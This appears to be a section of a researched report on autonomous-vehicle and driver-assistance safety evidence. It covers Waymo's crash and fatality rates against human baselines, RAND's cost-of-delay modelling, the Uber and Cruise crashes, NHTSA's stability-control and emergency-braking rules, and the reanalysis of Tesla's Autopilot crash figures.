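> 271.3 million miles × 1.34 deaths per 100 million = 3.6 deaths (2022 rate)

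The IIHS data are a closer match for Waymo's driving than the national rate, which includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. In the same urban areas, away from freeways, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. This figure counts vehicles rather than deaths, so a crash between two cars adds two to the total. It is arguably the better measure for a small fleet, because replacing one of the two drivers with a safer one can prevent the whole crash.

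Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash among the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. There has been at least one since. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The crash belongs in the count even though the Waymo could hardly have prevented it, because the human baseline also includes blameless drivers. Waymo does not publish deaths separately but includes them in its serious-injury category. That category contains only about three crashes, so few can have been fatal unless police reports are missing.

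Three to six deaths were expected and at least one occurred, which suggests that Waymo has saved between two and five lives so far. Chance alone could change this estimate by several lives in either direction.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how many miles it would take to do better. Suppose a fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, who at the time had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance of it driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−rate × *n*). To be 95 percent confident that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, one needs that chance to fall to 5 percent:

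> n = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles, with no deaths

Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026 and has since passed it, but a death occurred along the way. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and each further death raises it again. Passing the test would show only that the cars are no worse than the national average. If their death rate is close to the human one, measuring it to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years at Waymo's current pace.

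Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a result based on deaths alone. It points instead to a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the company ran the test itself, and reconstructing past crashes can't show whether the software might cause new kinds of fatal crash. The drop in serious injuries is probably better evidence, though it supports only an inference about deaths.

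### Objections to the comparison

Human drivers may be too low a standard for robotaxis, because they include impaired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between comparing robotaxis with how people actually drive and comparing them with how well a person could drive. The first comparison is right for estimating lives saved if the robotaxi replaces an average driver. If it mostly replaces sober professional taxi drivers, the benefit is smaller. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxi drivers across a wide range of crashes.

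Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This has little effect on measurements of past performance, because the baseline comes from the same areas, but it matters when someone applies the result elsewhere. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow, so neither side of the comparison includes it. The comparison also leaves out freeways, which accounted for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to analyse, and the pause in November will delay that analysis further.

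Applying these results to a new city calls for caution, even if its streets are similar. Jang's insurance model combines each city's own record with the average across four Waymo cities, and gives the city's record a weight of only 12 to 46 percent. So even after 116 million miles, an insurer setting a price for Phoenix or Los Angeles should rely more on the shared average than on that city's own crashes. For a city with no record, the insurer would have only the average.

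Empty cars complicate comparisons with human drivers, because a car with nobody in it has fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was hurt in 28 percent of crashes across all the driverless operators, against 66 percent of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. When the robotaxi had passengers, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap.

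That 42 percent applies to how often a crash causes injury, not how often the cars crash, so it doesn't reduce Waymo's benefit by 42 percent. As a rough correction, if the empty cars in the IIHS study had been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones, the 81 percent reduction would have been about 74 percent. Waymo adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag deployments is as large as the reduction in injuries. The extra miles that empty cars drive have a larger effect. If half of all miles are empty, the 82 percent reduction falls to 64 percent per mile with a passenger.

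Companies must report crashes but not miles, so every rate above depends on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. But Waymo would need to have overstated that mileage more than fivefold for its injury rate to match the human one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* also provides a check that doesn't require mileage. Human-driven vehicles in rear-end crashes are equally likely to strike or be struck, but Jang found that automated vehicles were struck about eight times for every time they struck another vehicle. This ratio can't show how often the cars crash, but it is consistent with them rarely causing rear-end crashes, which are a common type.

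### Gaps in the federal data

The federal reports can support these studies, but only after a lot of manual work. Several companies may report the same crash, and they redact parts of the narratives, sometimes entire ones. The reports use a different injury scale from the police. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so searching for "none" to find driverless crashes finds almost only Waymo crashes.

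Companies also write the narratives, and their wording can mislead both people and language models. Jang used a language model to classify the narratives and told it to ignore fault. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. Teoh and colleagues also relied on reading narratives, but they checked their judgements against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68 percent of the crashes they had marked "yes" and 16 percent of those marked "no".

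Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing hit its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data also omit vehicles that were not hit. For example, if a stalled robotaxi makes two other drivers swerve into each other, the crash does not count against the robotaxi.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports by location and to keep one clean record per crash. The order's 2025 amendment raised the damage threshold for crash reports, which should reduce trivial ones, but it did not require mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion" (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

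Continuous monitoring matters because a low average crash rate can hide a specific fault. CBT News notes that Waymo has been expanding despite a string of recalls and federal scrutiny of particular incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board opened one investigation after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A single crash barely changes a rate over 271 million miles, but the whole fleet runs similar software, so a fault in how it handles school zones or roadworks could recur in every city until Waymo fixes it. Individual incidents therefore still need investigating, even though the recalls don't refute the crash statistics.

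### Other companies' cars

Waymo's results don't show how safe other companies' robotaxis are. Cruise offered a similar service in San Francisco, where Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) put its driverless crash rate at 58.6 per million miles during its pilot and 63.9 in its later service. Waymo's rate was 14.1. These counts include very minor contacts, but such contacts don't fully explain Cruise's higher rate. Teoh and colleagues judged 35 percent of Cruise's crashes to be police-reportable, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's.

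A much wider gap appears in Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, tested Autoware, a free driverless system widely used in research. They first gave it 14 basic tasks in simulation, such as following another car or turning left across traffic, and it passed six. When someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk, it crashed in 79 percent of cases.

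Liu and colleagues then placed Autoware in simulated traffic modelled on real driving. To save time, they made dangerous situations more common than in real life and corrected for this afterwards. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers in Michigan. They acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems, and nobody is running a taxi service on the version they tested. Still, Autoware and Waymo's software are both SAE level 4, so the level doesn't measure how safely a car drives.

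The same team tested a Tesla with its supervised driving software on two of the tasks on a real track, and it passed both. The team meant to demonstrate the method. The test covered only two tasks and used an older version of the software, so it is no basis for judging Tesla's robotaxis.

Tesla's road record is also inconclusive so far, because its total of 10 million robotaxi miles may include some with a human supervisor. At the average human crash rate Waymo uses as its baseline, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, including two serious ones. If Tesla reported its full mileage by city and separated out the supervised miles, the data would therefore be enough to show whether its cars injure people much less often than human drivers do, but not enough to compare serious injuries, let alone deaths.

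## The argument that waiting costs lives

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, then each year that regulators keep them off the road leads to more deaths. Waymo's crash record has strengthened this argument, but the best-known version dates from 2017, when Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND published *The Enemy of Good*. They asked how safe the cars should be before the public can buy them, and compared allowing sales once the cars were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

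### How the RAND model works

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates how many lives driverless cars would save under assumptions the user supplies. The user enters the growth in driving without driverless cars, any change in the safety of ordinary cars, and when driverless cars arrive and how far they spread. The user also enters how much extra driving they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model then calculates each year's road deaths with and without driverless cars, and the difference is the number of lives saved. It does not predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve.

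Kalra and Groves used 500 scenarios to compare allowing sales of self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are much safer. Allowing sales earlier saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them. In some, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. But the scenarios are combinations of assumptions that the two researchers thought plausible. If all 500 leave out the same possibility, the uniform long-term result is no evidence against it.

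RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives one pair of scenarios in detail:

| | Release at 10 percent safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| About 90 percent safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80 percent of US miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A rough calculation comes close to reproducing the gap. Suppose that the cars' share of driving rises in a straight line to 80 percent, that deaths without them would be the same every year, and that nobody drives more because of them. Measured in years' worth of road deaths, the savings by 2070 are:

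> release in 2040: 30 years × 40% average share × 90% safer = 10.8
>
> release in 2020: 1.4 before 2035 + 19.6 afterwards = 21.0

As in RAND's example, early release saves about 1.9 times as many lives as waiting. It saves more than nine tenths of them after 2035, when the cars are nearly perfect. The imperfect early cars save few people directly, but selling them starts adoption 20 years sooner.

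So the length of the wait matters most. In the rough calculation, the two policies would save about the same number of lives if developers could make the cars 90 percent safer by about 2026 without selling any, because RAND assumed that people would adopt the safer cars faster. With a shorter wait, the stricter policy would save more lives. It did not do so in any of RAND's scenarios, so the rough calculation may slightly overstate the benefit of waiting.

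RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle start-up, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report. The report was peer reviewed, and RAND funded it from gifts and its own income. Kalra's connection to the industry is a good reason to check the report's assumptions.

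### Whether safety needs wide deployment

Kalra and Groves expected a long wait because driving software improves with experience, and small test fleets gather miles slowly. They accepted that waiting might lead to few additional deaths if the cars could improve quickly without widespread deployment, but wrote that such conditions "seem implausible".

Waymo's record suggests otherwise. In December 2023, the company reported 85 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers after about 7 million driverless miles, a distance Americans drive in little more than a minute. By June 2026, after nearly 40 times as many miles, the figure was 82 percent. Waymo's methods and cities changed in between, so the two figures don't establish whether the cars improved with experience. But the large reduction came when Waymo's cars did almost none of the country's driving.

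It is reasonable to infer that a taxi service on mapped city streets can become much safer than human drivers without wide deployment. But RAND's scenarios involved cars that consumers would own and eventually use for most of the country's driving, and learning to handle snow, freeways and rural roads may take many more miles. The inference is also based on only one operator, and Cruise, which drove in the same city, crashed about four times as often per mile.

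The record also does not prove that delay would have been better. Waymo was allowed to carry passengers without a driver, so its success is evidence for limited release, not for keeping the cars off the road until they are nearly perfect. If anything, that success now supports expansion within the areas Waymo already serves, where an 82 percent cut in injury crashes would meet RAND's 75 percent threshold but not its 90 percent one.

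The 10 percent threshold is harder to defend. If cars are 10 percent safer per mile, 11 percent more driving cancels the benefit, and Fagnant and Kockelman assumed that each car would at first be driven 20 percent more. Kalra acknowledged that a regulator would also struggle to tell whether a car had met the threshold, because measuring the death rate takes so many miles of driving.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's objection that society might not accept fewer total deaths if more cyclists died. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* likewise treats lower net harm, or a positive risk balance, as only a starting point.

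The RAND report was more cautious than its publicity. In the press release, Kalra called it "sensible" to allow cars just moderately safer than human drivers. But according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the report warned that a standard just above the human average might be too permissive given what the public expects of machines. It suggested that a middle ground "may prove to save the most lives overall".

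### Backlash after the Uber and Cruise crashes

Groves warned in 2017, in remarks reproduced by Consumer Watchdog, that if the public was unprepared for deaths, "Maybe the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years." The wait in RAND's example is equally long, so releasing the technology too early could cause the delay that early release was meant to avoid.

The first serious test of this argument came on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the human operator, who was looking down towards a phone. The company had also switched off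 Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

Five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Streetsblog USA (2019) reports that after the crash Uber went back to two, expanded their training and enabled automatic emergency stops. Uber could have done all of this before the crash without waiting for better software, so it had options besides releasing a flawed system and waiting for a perfect one.

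On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, who fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over them. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), it stopped and then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, reaching 7 mph. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites rules against unsafe vehicles and against misrepresenting safety information. Fortune (2023) reported that the DMV had accused Cruise of withholding video of the crash. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Three days after the suspension, it paused driverless operations across its whole fleet.

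General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM cited growing competition and the time and resources needed to expand. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence, and that safety was also a factor in the failure of Uber's self-driving programme.

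The backlash hurt these two companies far more than it hurt the technology. Californians took fewer than 200,000 commercial self-driving rides in May 2024 and more than 1.2 million in December 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Autonomous car use in California surges 500% since 2024* (2026). But Kalra worried about a backlash against "even a relatively safe autonomous vehicle", and neither crash quite fits that description. Uber's safety management was poor, and Cruise had a high crash rate and lost the regulator's trust. A death plainly caused by a car with a good record would be a better test of Kalra's concern.

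### The 1,300 lives in California

The cost-of-delay argument soon reached state politics. Harger (2024), in *AVs in California Could Have Saved Up to 1,300 Lives*, argued against a California bill that would have let cities ban driverless cars. Harger, an economist at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, started with the state's road deaths in 2020 to 2022. She supposed that driverless cars had replaced a share of human-driven ones and applied Waymo's 85 percent reduction to that share. The result was 135 lives saved if 1.3 percent of cars drove themselves, 331 at 3.2 percent and 1,342 at 13 percent. Working backwards from the largest number gives the baseline:

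> 1,342 ÷ (0.13 × 0.85) = about 12,100 deaths over three years

Harger thus applied one company's figure for injury crashes to deaths across the whole state, freeways and rural roads included.

Adoption is the bigger problem. At the national death rate for 2022, 12,100 deaths in three years would correspond to about 300 billion miles of driving a year, and 13 percent of that is 39 billion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* puts autonomous test driving in California at 9.1 million miles in 2023, not counting commercial service. City vetoes can't explain a gap that large, because nobody was building nearly enough driverless cars.

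Later accounts omitted the 13 percent. When the bill's sponsor shelved it, Chamber of Progress said in *Sen. Cortese shelves SB 915 following vocal opposition* that California could save 1,300 lives in three years by allowing statewide deployment. Goldin (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles Would Have Saved Lives in California and New York*, attributed the 1,300 lives to "full deployment", but by Harger's method, replacing every car would have saved about 10,300.

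### Slotkin's article and the replies

Writing in the *New York Times* in December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin made a public health case for rolling out robotaxis without delay. Zipper (2026) responded a month later to Slotkin and other enthusiasts in the Bloomberg article *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*.

In the near term, faster expansion would save few lives. Waymo's current driving saves perhaps two a year, so a fleet ten times as large might save 20. Much larger estimates assume that a year lost now delays mass adoption by a year. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, makes this argument in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, estimating that a year's delay would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 avoidable deaths or more. A regulator's decision could cause that delay only if regulation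 is what is holding the cars back. GM's reasons for leaving the robotaxi business suggest that money and time can be obstacles too.

Zipper reported that independent researchers were unconvinced that robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis". The IIHS study published six months later answers much of that objection, although it still relied on Waymo's mileage data. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed to two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, neither of them Waymo's fault, a higher rate than American drivers' one death per 80 million miles. But human drivers would average 1.6 deaths over that distance, so the difference could easily be chance. The second fatal crash lowers the estimate of lives Waymo has saved so far to between one and four.

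Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because past miles may be weak evidence about the new version. That would be sensible for common crashes, but it would make death rates nearly impossible to measure, since Koopman thinks Waymo needs about 2 billion miles for a clear comparison.

Zipper also warned that extra driving could offset the safety gains. If the cars were 20 percent safer but increased total driving by 30 percent, crashes would rise by 4 percent. With Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, driving would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel the benefit.

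His strongest point is that alternatives such as speed limiters, traffic cameras and roundabouts already work, and that many would cost far less than replacing human drivers. *As Vision Zero hopes fade, a 5-year goal can help us reset* (Harkey, 2025) estimates that a national speed limit of 65 mph would save 2,083 lives.

Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, had made a similar case against earlier advocates, including RAND and John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive. Krafcik had predicted that autonomous vehicles would prevent 1.25 million deaths a year, roughly every road death in the world. Bailey and Erickson pointed out that this assumed the cars would work as well on India's often unmarked roads as on American ones. They preferred the Safe System approach, in which engineers accept that drivers make mistakes and design roads so that fewer mistakes are fatal. Minnesota adopted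 it, and road deaths there fell by 40 percent in ten years. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, but the approach doesn't depend on a technology that few people can use.

These measures also have adoption problems, since a speed limit saves lives only after legislators pass it and drivers obey it. They are more relevant to how a city spends public money than to whether it gives a robotaxi company a permit, because it can both allow robotaxis and build roundabouts. Zipper accepts this, but he worries that officials will use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to put off unpopular road changes, though he names no city that has done so.

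## Driver assistance: stability control, automatic braking and Autopilot

Some of the safety devices carmakers have added to cars over the decades are old or common enough to test the forecasts made for them. Electronic stability control has been mandatory on new American cars since the 2012 model year. Automatic emergency braking was on about 90 percent of new cars by 2022, before any rule required it. The evidence for Tesla's Autopilot is much weaker, because the best-known figure, a 40 percent fall in crashes, came from a calculation with much of the mileage data missing.

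### Stability control

NHTSA made stability control mandatory in 2007. Its *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) forecast that the technology would save 5,319 to 9,611 lives a year once every passenger vehicle had it. NHTSA attributed only 1,547 to 2,534 of those lives to the rule itself, using the same 71 percent baseline as in its proposal.

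The forecast for stability control had unusually good evidence. By the 2006 model year, 29 percent of new vehicles had the device, so NHTSA could study real crashes instead of guessing how a future product would perform. NHTSA estimated that stability control would cut single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for SUVs. It expected larger reductions in rollovers, of 71 percent for cars and 84 percent for SUVs (*National Highway Traffic Safety Administration April 6, 2007*, 2007). Studies from Europe and Japan had also found large reductions.

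NHTSA's researchers repeated the analysis in 2011 and found 55 percent fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes for cars and 50 percent fewer for light trucks and vans, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. These figures cover only fatal crashes, so they can't show whether the earlier estimates were slightly high or low, but they confirm that the effect was large.

NHTSA later estimated that stability control saved 896 lives in 2011 and 1,949 in 2015. That is well short of 5,319, but many older cars still lacked the device. The rule's phase-in schedule allows a rough correction. It required stability control on 55 percent of 2009 models, 75 percent of 2010 models, 95 percent of 2011 models and all later ones. Suppose that earlier models add about one more year's worth of equipped vehicles, and that the whole fleet amounts to 16 years of sales:

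> 0.55 + 0.75 + 0.95 + 4 + 1 = 7.25 years' worth of equipped vehicles by 2015
>
> 7.25 ÷ 16 = 45 percent of the fleet
>
> 1,949 ÷ 0.45 = about 4,300 lives a year with every vehicle equipped

That is about a fifth below the bottom of the forecast range. Most of the gap probably reflects a smaller baseline. NHTSA based its forecast on the roughly 43,500 American road deaths in 2005, and by 2015 annual deaths had fallen to about 35,500. The forecast can't strictly be scored until nearly all old cars are off the road. But the effect per use looks close to the low end of NHTSA's prediction, a much better result than any of the adoption forecasts for driverless cars.

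The adoption forecast for new vehicles was met largely because the law required adoption. NHTSA's own rule set the percentage for each model year, so the main remaining uncertainty was how quickly owners would scrap their old cars.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the rule. The 71 percent baseline came from plans that carmakers submitted in the summer of 2006, but Congress had told NHTSA in 2005 to write a standard for preventing rollovers. Some carmakers may have been preparing for a mandate they expected. If so, the rule saved more lives than NHTSA attributed to it.

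### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't. In 2016 twenty carmakers, with over 99 percent of the American market, promised to make a low-speed version standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, about 90 percent of the light vehicles built that year had it. So adoption can be quick and predictable without a mandate if nearly every manufacturer makes the same promise. But the promise did not cover speeds above 25 mph, where the vast majority of deaths occur.

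NHTSA's rule of May 2024 requires much more. A car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake for an imminent collision with another vehicle at up to 90 mph, even if it can't avoid the impact (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

NHTSA forecast that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries. The rule's summary gives these as yearly figures, but its benefits chapter gives them as totals over the lifetime of one model year's vehicles. The two are equivalent only once compliant cars have replaced the whole fleet. In the first year after the deadline, almost every car on the road would still be an older one, so the rule would save far fewer people.

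NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved measures only the gain from better automatic braking, because the agency assumed that every new car would have some form of automatic braking anyway. This is why the estimate may seem small compared with the number of deaths. NHTSA expects 124 of the lives to be saved in rear-end crashes and 238 in crashes with pedestrians. The rear-end crashes it considered kill about 400 people a year, and the pedestrian crashes kill about 2,500.

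NHTSA cites IIHS estimates that automatic braking systems already on the road reduce front-to-rear crashes by 50 percent and pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent. These estimates are good evidence that the technology works in common crashes, but they don't test the forecast of 362 lives saved. Most front-to-rear crashes only damage property, and 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, when cameras have more trouble detecting people. A system could prevent half of all front-to-rear crashes but a much smaller share of the fatal ones.

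Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but the deadline may not hold. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024 and sued in January 2025. Its president, John Bozzella, said the rule would make vehicles more expensive and "won't really improve driver or pedestrian safety". The court paused the case while the new administration reviewed the rule.

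On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests had shown that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. In 2024 NHTSA had expected most cars to need only new software and 5 percent to need a second sensor as well. The tests cast some doubt on that forecast, though carmakers did not have to meet the standard in 2025.

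If NHTSA's own estimate is right, the delay has a price:

> 2 model years × 362 lives = 724 lives over those vehicles' lifetimes

The actual harm from the delay would be smaller if many carmakers met the standard early, as NHTSA expected, or if rushed systems braked for no reason and caused crashes. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group found it especially confusing that the same department was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

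The proposal is still open for comment, so September 2029 remains the legal deadline, and it is too early to check the forecasts of adoption and lives saved under the 2024 rule. With a mandate, forecasters don't have to predict what customers will buy, but they still have to predict whether the government will keep to its schedule.

### The 40 percent claim for Autosteer

Autopilot does far more of the driving than automatic braking does. According to NHTSA, it combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front. It is a level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times.

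In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove under a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and reported in January 2017 that the crash rate of Teslas had fallen by almost 40 percent after Autosteer was installed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted the figure the same day. It received wide attention as an apparent government endorsement of Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The Drive's *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* argues that the figure ended any momentum towards regulating the system.

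NHTSA had not published the crash counts or mileage behind the figure. Quality Control Systems, a small research company in Maryland, requested them in February 2017 and sued when the agency did not provide them. NHTSA argued that releasing the data would harm Tesla's competitive position, but the government handed the data over in November 2018 after an unfavourable court ruling.

The resulting reanalysis, Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), first reproduced the 40 percent. NHTSA had counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, among 43,781 cars:

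> before Autosteer: 86 crashes ÷ 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles
>
> after Autosteer: 192 crashes ÷ 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles, or 39 percent fewer

The problem was with the figure of 64.8 million miles. NHTSA needed each car's odometer reading when Autosteer was installed to divide its mileage into "before" and "after". Only 5,714 cars, or 13 percent, had a recorded reading that established this. For 8,881 others, Tesla supplied one reading from before the installation and another from after it. NHTSA left out the miles driven between the two readings, about 58 million in total.

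Another 14,260 cars had no earlier mileage reading. For these cars, NHTSA counted 15 crashes before Autosteer but no miles. It also counted three crashes and no miles before Autosteer for 14,791 cars that it assumed had been sold with Autosteer installed. Leaving out miles inflates a crash rate, and NHTSA left out a much larger share of the miles before Autosteer than after it.

A rough repair shows how much this could matter. Remove the 18 earlier crashes that have no miles to go with them, and divide the missing 58 million miles equally between the two periods:

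> before: 68 crashes ÷ 93.8 million miles = 0.72 per million miles
>
> after: 192 crashes ÷ 264.9 million miles = 0.72 per million miles

With an equal division, the benefit disappears, but that division is only a guess, and a different one would produce a small benefit or a small harm. Peter Bishop of Adelard, a British safety consultancy, reached a similar view. In an email quoted in Morgan's *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW* (2019), he wrote that if the reanalysis was correct, Autosteer made "little or no difference" to how often airbags deployed.

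For the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the crash rate rose by 59 percent after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is no more reliable as a measure of Autosteer's effect than the original 40 percent figure. A car wrecked beyond repair before Autosteer became available could never have it installed, so the data leave out some of the worst early crashes. The company also found that cars with more miles were less likely to have had a crash, the opposite of what one would expect, which may mean the data are faulty. It said it could not judge how trustworthy the data were.

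The best comparison would have used Teslas of the same model and year that never had Autopilot. NHTSA asked Tesla only about cars equipped with it, so that comparison was impossible.

By May 2018 NHTSA was describing its own assessment as "cursory". When the reanalysis came out in February 2019, the agency said it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. The investigator and the reviewer responsible for the original work had not answered the company's invitations to discuss it. So neither the 40 percent figure nor the 59 percent figure should be used in a forecast.

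### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla began publishing its own safety comparisons in 2018. Its first quarterly report gave one crash or "crash-like event" for every 3.34 million miles with Autopilot on, and one for every 1.92 million miles without it. It gave the U.S. average as one crash every 492,000 miles. A reader could conclude that Autopilot makes a car nearly seven times as safe as an average one.

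Several differences make the national comparison unfair. Teslas were newer than the average car, and their owners included few teenagers, who crash more than middle-aged drivers. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Tesla has since explained that it counts crashes in which an airbag or another restraint deployed, whereas the national figure includes minor collisions reported to the police.

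The national figure, however, makes ordinary drivers look safer than they are because it counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles.

Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot removes most of the difference in cars and some of the difference in drivers. On Tesla's figures, Autopilot then has 43 percent fewer crashes per mile. But this comparison still mixes different roads. To see how much that could matter, suppose that 95 percent of Autopilot miles and 30 percent of other Tesla miles are on freeways, and that drivers crash twice as often per mile on other roads. These numbers are invented, because Tesla's report did not separate the miles by road type. Setting the freeway crash rate at 1:

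> manual driving, on its own mix of roads: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2 = 1.70
>
> manual driving, on Autopilot's mix of roads: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05
>
> 1.92 million × 1.70 ÷ 1.05 = 3.11 million miles per crash

If other roads are twice as dangerous as freeways, Teslas driven on the same roads would go 3.11 million miles between crashes without Autopilot and 3.34 million with it. That shrinks the 43 percent reduction in crashes to 7 percent. If other roads were three times as dangerous, Autopilot would have about 25 percent more crashes than manual driving. If they were only one and a half times as dangerous, it would have about 24 percent fewer. Tesla's figures are therefore compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or harm.

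A before-and-after comparison like NHTSA's avoids this problem because it counts all of a car's miles, whether or not Autopilot is on. If NHTSA's mileage data had been complete, its comparison would have been better evidence than anything in Tesla's report.

### When the driver stops watching

Insurance claims can be used to check Autopilot's safety without relying on Tesla's mileage data or its definition of a crash. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, studied claims for the Model S in 2018. Quality Control Systems Corp. reports that enabling Autopilot was associated with 13 percent fewer collision claims, which pay for damage to the insured person's own car. HLDI found no statistically significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. These results are consistent with a modest benefit, but Waymo did far better on insurance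 claims, with about 90 percent fewer liability claims than human drivers.

Other companies' systems have not done much better. In 2024 IIHS and HLDI examined partial automation from Nissan and BMW and found little evidence that it prevented crashes. These cars also had automatic braking and other safety features, so the research tested whether adding continuous steering and speed control prevented more crashes than those features alone.

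One reason it might not is that drivers pay less attention. Suppose that a driver meets 10,000 hazards and fails to deal with one in a thousand, which leads to 10 crashes. A system that handles 90 percent of the hazards leaves 1,000 for the driver, so an equally careful driver would now have one crash. But if the driver is looking at a phone and misses one in a hundred, there are 10 crashes again:

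> without the system: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 crashes
>
> with the system and an attentive driver: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 crash
>
> with the system and an inattentive driver: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 crashes

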